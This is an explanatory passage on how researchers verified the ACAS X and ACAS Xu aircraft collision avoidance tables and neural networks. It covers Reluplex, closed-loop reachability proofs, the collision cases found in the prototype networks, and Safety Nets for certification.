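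In one of the unsafe cases, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the crew's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would cross in altitude early enough to pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory is not to climb. The crew level off after gaining about 155 feet, the other aircraft descends about 1,110 feet, and they pass 67 feet apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began to improve.

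Some mismatches are not faults, because the model assumes the crew will follow an advisory forever, whereas ACAS X might strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later. The optimisation delays some alerts because it can count on these later changes. Other mismatches involve extreme cases, such as an aircraft climbing at 10,000 feet per minute. The percentages are also calculated over a grid with more points where aircraft are close together, so they do not represent the traffic that crews meet.

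The proof has gaps in the other direction too. The model excludes turns, sensor errors and another aircraft with its own collision avoidance system. The comparison leaves out the costs that ACAS X adds in flight, and it covers only the grid points. Between grid points, the device averages the stored costs, which can produce an advisory that is best at none of the neighbouring points. In an invented example, "Climb" costs 0 at one point and 10 at the next, "Descend" costs 10 and 0, and "Level off" costs 4 at both. Halfway between, "Climb" and "Descend" both cost 5, so the device chooses "Level off".

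The researchers and the developers discussed how ACAS X itself could use the safe regions. One option was to check each advisory in flight and replace it if it fell outside its region. A proved rule would then override the optimised table, but this might also bring back early alerts that the optimisation had removed for good reasons.

### Probabilities instead of guarantees

In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), von Essen and Giannakopoulou calculated how likely various failures are, rather than whether the other aircraft is in a safe region. They rebuilt the 2011 design from its published description and applied probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability of an event over all paths in a model rather than estimating it from a sample.

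From the worst starting state, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 7 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded immediately, it fell to about 2 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. Almost all the risk in the model therefore came from late or missing responses. Real crews often respond late or weakly, so the lower figure is a poor guide to the risk in actual flights.

Even when the pilot responded promptly, the analysis found odd behaviour. In one encounter, the logic advised a climb for two seconds, gave no advisory for one second, then advised a descent. The designers had penalised reversals to prevent such changes, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest that the logic may have avoided that penalty by ending the first advisory before issuing the opposite one. With the values that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose, the penalty is 0.01 for a reversal and 0.0099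 for a second without an advisory followed by a new alert.

They also found a zone of silence. If two level aircraft are within 100 feet of each other in height and less than about 12 seconds from meeting, the logic gives no advice at some point even though the chance of an NMAC exceeds 10%. An encounter that begins 40 seconds out reaches this zone with a probability of at most 0.3%.

When they recomputed the table on a finer grid with the same costs, the total cost fell, as it should, but only because the table alerted less often. It also allowed more NMACs. An analysis of one table is therefore weak evidence about the next. Jeannin and colleagues make a similar objection to this approach, which also inherits many assumptions from the model that produced the table. Their safe regions do not depend on the table, so they can reuse the regions for each new version.

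### Verifying a network is a search over cases

Researchers can check a table one entry at a time, but a network also gives outputs for every point between those entries. A proof is still possible because each unit in the network passes on either its weighted sum or zero. Once researchers fix which of the two each unit does, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can decide whether any input in a given range violates a property.

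A small example, again with invented numbers, shows the idea. Let *x* be the distance to another aircraft in thousands of feet, between 0 and 4. One unit computes *x* − 1 and another computes 3 − *x*, each replaced by zero if negative. The network adds the two results and subtracts 0.5, which gives the amount by which "clear of conflict" costs more than "strong left". To prove that the device never prefers "clear of conflict" to "strong left", the total must always be positive:

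- Below *x* = 1, only the second unit is active and the total is 2.5 − *x*, which is more than 1.5.
- Between 1 and 3, both are active and the total is exactly 1.5.
- Above 3, only the first is active and the total is *x* − 1.5, which is again more than 1.5.

The two units cannot both be inactive, because *x* would have to be below 1 and above 3, so three short checks cover infinitely many inputs. But each ACAS Xu prototype network has 300 units, which makes 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Most are impossible for any given range of inputs, and the hard part is ruling them out without listing them.

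Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first solver of its kind designed for such networks. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. It first ignores the link between each unit's weighted sum and its output, and solves the remaining constraints. Then it repairs any unit whose output doesn't match its sum, and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs to the same unit keep failing. It ends by either finding an input that violates the property or proving that none exists.

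The paper reports tests of ten properties of the prototype networks. One concerns another aircraft 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, between 8 and 23 degrees to the right of the nose and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Both aircraft are slow, and they will lose vertical separation in five seconds. The network must then advise a strong left turn, even if its previous advisory was a weak right.

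Verification is NP-complete, so in the worst case all known methods take exponentially longer as the network grows. In practice, tools improved quickly. Jia and Rinard reported in 2021 that the best verifier could settle each case of the first four properties within ten minutes, but still needed 1.7 hours for the seventh. Another tool, ReluVal, verified the strong-left property in 0.6 seconds on a network Jia and Rinard had trained, and in 171 seconds on a larger network.

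Jia and Rinard proposed avoiding the search by rounding every input to a grid before it reaches the network. The property then covers only 60 possible inputs, which they could run through either network in 0.002 seconds. Running all 860,672 grid points took less than a second. However, the proof applies only to a device that rounds its inputs in flight. For unrounded networks, no tool in a 2023 comparison cited by Christensen and colleagues could both settle every question and handle large problems.

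### Why sensible advice is not enough

The Reluplex properties are open-loop, meaning they concern the advisory a network gives for a certain input, not where the aircraft goes next. A network could satisfy a property that requires it to advise a turn whenever another aircraft is dead ahead, and still not prevent a collision. The turn might come too late, or the network might advise a strong left turn one second and a strong right turn the next, so that the aircraft flies almost straight on.

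To prove that the aircraft miss each other, researchers need a closed-loop property, which covers the motion of both aircraft as the device gives one advisory after another. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved such properties for networks in the simplified HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS. The method has four steps:

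1. Divide all possible states into small cells, and use a verifier to find every advisory the network could give anywhere in each cell.
2. Start with every cell in which an encounter could begin.
3. Find all the cells the aircraft could reach a second later under any of those advisories.
4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If it has never included an NMAC, none can occur in the model.

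The method overestimates what can happen because it treats any advisory found in a cell as possible at every point in that cell. A successful proof is therefore reliable, but a proof can fail even when the system is safe.

| System | Condition | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Crew accelerate exactly as expected | At least 390 feet apart vertically when the aircraft meet horizontally |
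| VerticalCAS | Acceleration up to 5 feet per second squared off | At least 101 feet |
| VerticalCAS | Acceleration up to 6 feet per second squared off | None |
| VerticalCAS | Response up to 3 seconds late | None, unless the device may reverse only once |
| HorizontalCAS | Exact turn rates, speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second | At least 1,046 feet apart horizontally |
| HorizontalCAS | Turn rates slightly off | None, until retrained to alert more often |
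| HorizontalCAS | Both aircraft equally fast | None |
| HorizontalCAS | Position errors of up to 5% | None |

The other aircraft flies level throughout the VerticalCAS proofs. In the basic HorizontalCAS proof it also flies straight.

The failure with late pilots comes from repeated reversals. If the other aircraft is slightly higher, the network advises a descent, but the pilot may still be following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the pilot has climbed past the other aircraft, the network reverses its advice, and the pilot again responds late. Forbidding a second reversal restored the guarantee. This supports a similar restriction in ACAS X, although its designers added it mainly to avoid confusing crews.

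Checking positions once a second can also miss a collision between two checks. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, criticised an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for this. The objection does not affect the basic HorizontalCAS result, because the two aircraft close at no more than 385 feet per second and so cannot get from 1,046 feet to within 500 feet in one second.

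### Collisions in the early prototype

Bak and Tran tried to prove the same kind of property for the 45 prototype networks, over their full range of speeds. They made assumptions that favoured the device, namely that its sensors were perfect, that its own aircraft followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and that the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed.

They worked backwards from every possible NMAC, calculating where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and keeping only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this until they ran out of states or reached a distance of 60,760 feet, where the device first becomes active. To keep the search finite, they rounded the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid, and calculated the networks' inputs from the rounded values. Jia and Rinard had instead rounded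 the inputs themselves. Whenever they found a path to an NMAC, they replayed it with the original networks to make sure the rounding hadn't caused it.

The search usually found a genuine near mid-air collision (NMAC) in less than a minute. In the most troubling case, the aircraft would have missed each other if the device had issued no advisory. The aircraft carrying the device was flying at 68 knots, and another was approaching from behind at the same height at 652 knots.

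| Time (seconds) | Distance (feet) | Advisory | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | None | The slow aircraft is about 2,200 feet to the left of the fast one's path and moving away from it |
| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right | It begins to turn back towards the path |
| 18 | 43,699 | Weak right | The two are flying almost parallel, with the slow aircraft about 2,600 feet to the side |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right | The slow aircraft is heading across the path at an angle of 53 degrees |
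| 61 | 254 | Strong right | NMAC |

On their original courses, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. If the slow aircraft had stopped turning even at 18 seconds, the fast one would have passed 2,600 feet to its right. But the networks kept advising a right turn until the slow aircraft had turned nearly 90 degrees and was in front of the fast one. The slow aircraft had followed the advisories, no sensor had failed, and the fast aircraft had done nothing unexpected.

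Another of the NMACs suggests that the networks can go wrong when the other aircraft passes directly behind. A few seconds before the NMAC, they switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one just as this happened. At that point the other aircraft's measured direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although the aircraft has hardly moved. These values are at opposite ends of the networks' input range, so a tiny change in position can produce a very different output. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes errors in HorizontalCAS networks, and suggest using the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs, since these don't jump.

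It is less clear how much these cases matter in practice, since a 68-knot drone will rarely share an altitude with a 652-knot jet. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters at the same height with random speeds and directions, they found about 17 NMACs in every 1.5 million, mostly between a very slow aircraft and a very fast one. Still, the cases show that the prototype is not safe across the full range of speeds its designers trained it for. The finding doesn't extend to the published standard, which uses no neural networks.

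Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system never reaches an NMAC at any of the one-second checks if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 590 to 710 knots). Most unmanned aircraft fly slower than that. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could also cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the zone would fix this, but they did not do so for this proof. At 964 feet per second, just below the proven range, they found an NMAC with the original networks.

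At the fixed low speeds Julian and Kochenderfer had used, the rounded prototype passed in about a minute. Their analysis of smaller networks had taken 227 hours of processor time, but the results are not equivalent because their method covers networks that work without rounding.

### Safety Nets

A Safety Net corrects a network's mistakes with a table. To build one, engineers run the network on every point in the original table's grid and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the device uses the stored correction for its current state if there is one, and the network's advisory otherwise. The combination therefore matches the original table exactly at the grid points, however poor the network is, although a worse network requires more stored corrections.

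Researchers first proposed the design for ACAS Xu in 2021, and Christensen and colleagues released an open-source version in 2026. Their networks were right at 99.65% of the points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS. With the corrections, the two systems took up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes respectively. Christensen and colleagues report reductions of almost a thousandfold and slightly more than tenfold from the 4 gibibytes or more that a full ACAS X table needs.

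That comparison is too favorable to the method, because the simplified systems have much smaller tables to begin with. The HorizontalCAS table takes up about 41 megabytes, according to Julian and Kochenderfer. Since these Safety Nets keep only the best advisory and discard the costs, a fairer comparison is with a plain list that uses one byte for each grid point. That list would take up about 2 mebibytes for HorizontalCAS and 35 for VerticalCAS, less than the Safety Nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter packing would shrink the VerticalCAS list to about 20 mebibytes. For the published ACAS Xu tables, binary decision diagrams already reproduce every advisory exactly in a few megabytes per table. A Safety Net's real advantage is that its guarantee doesn't depend on understanding the network.

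The guarantee applies only at the grid points. In flight, the device rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest point, whereas ACAS X averages the table values at the surrounding points, so the two may give different advice between points. For the 2021 version, by contrast, the designers divided the states into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They stored corrections for any box where the proof failed. This work covered only aircraft at the same height flying at two fixed speeds.

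### What certification would still require

Aviation software standards call for a complete specification of each component and evidence that the component meets it. Clavière and colleagues explain that this rarely works for a neural network, because its specification is usually just a set of examples and training doesn't guarantee that the network will reproduce even those. Collision avoidance is an unusually favourable case, because the original table specifies the right advisory at every grid point.

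Christensen and colleagues use this to argue that a Safety Net meets several objectives in guidance from the European regulator, EASA. One objective is a numerical limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on those used to test it. Statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. A Safety Net has been checked on every input it can receive after rounding, so the difference in performance is zero.

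The argument shows only that the device copies the table, even if EASA accepts it. The table could still contain unsafe advisories like those Jeannin and colleagues found. An applicant would therefore need separate evidence about the table and about how the aircraft move when they follow its advisories.

Engineers would also have to build a Safety Net at full scale. Each of the 40 parts of HorizontalCAS has 53,792 grid points, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion per part. The full system must also handle several aircraft at once, which it does by comparing costs that these Safety Nets discard.

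The proof must also match the equipment. Computers round their results, and different processors may round differently, which can change which advisory is chosen when two have almost the same score. Jia and Rinard note that verifiers often ignore this, and that Reluplex has occasionally reported violations that weren't real. They recommend running the check on the same software and hardware that will fly, which is practical when the number of inputs is finite.

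Regulators set safety targets for the aircraft as a whole, such as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the example Clavière and colleagues give. An aircraft using a perfect copy of a perfect table could still miss that target if a transponder reported the wrong altitude or a crew turned the wrong way. Applicants have to use service records and tests to estimate how often these errors happen, because a proof can only include those rates as assumptions.
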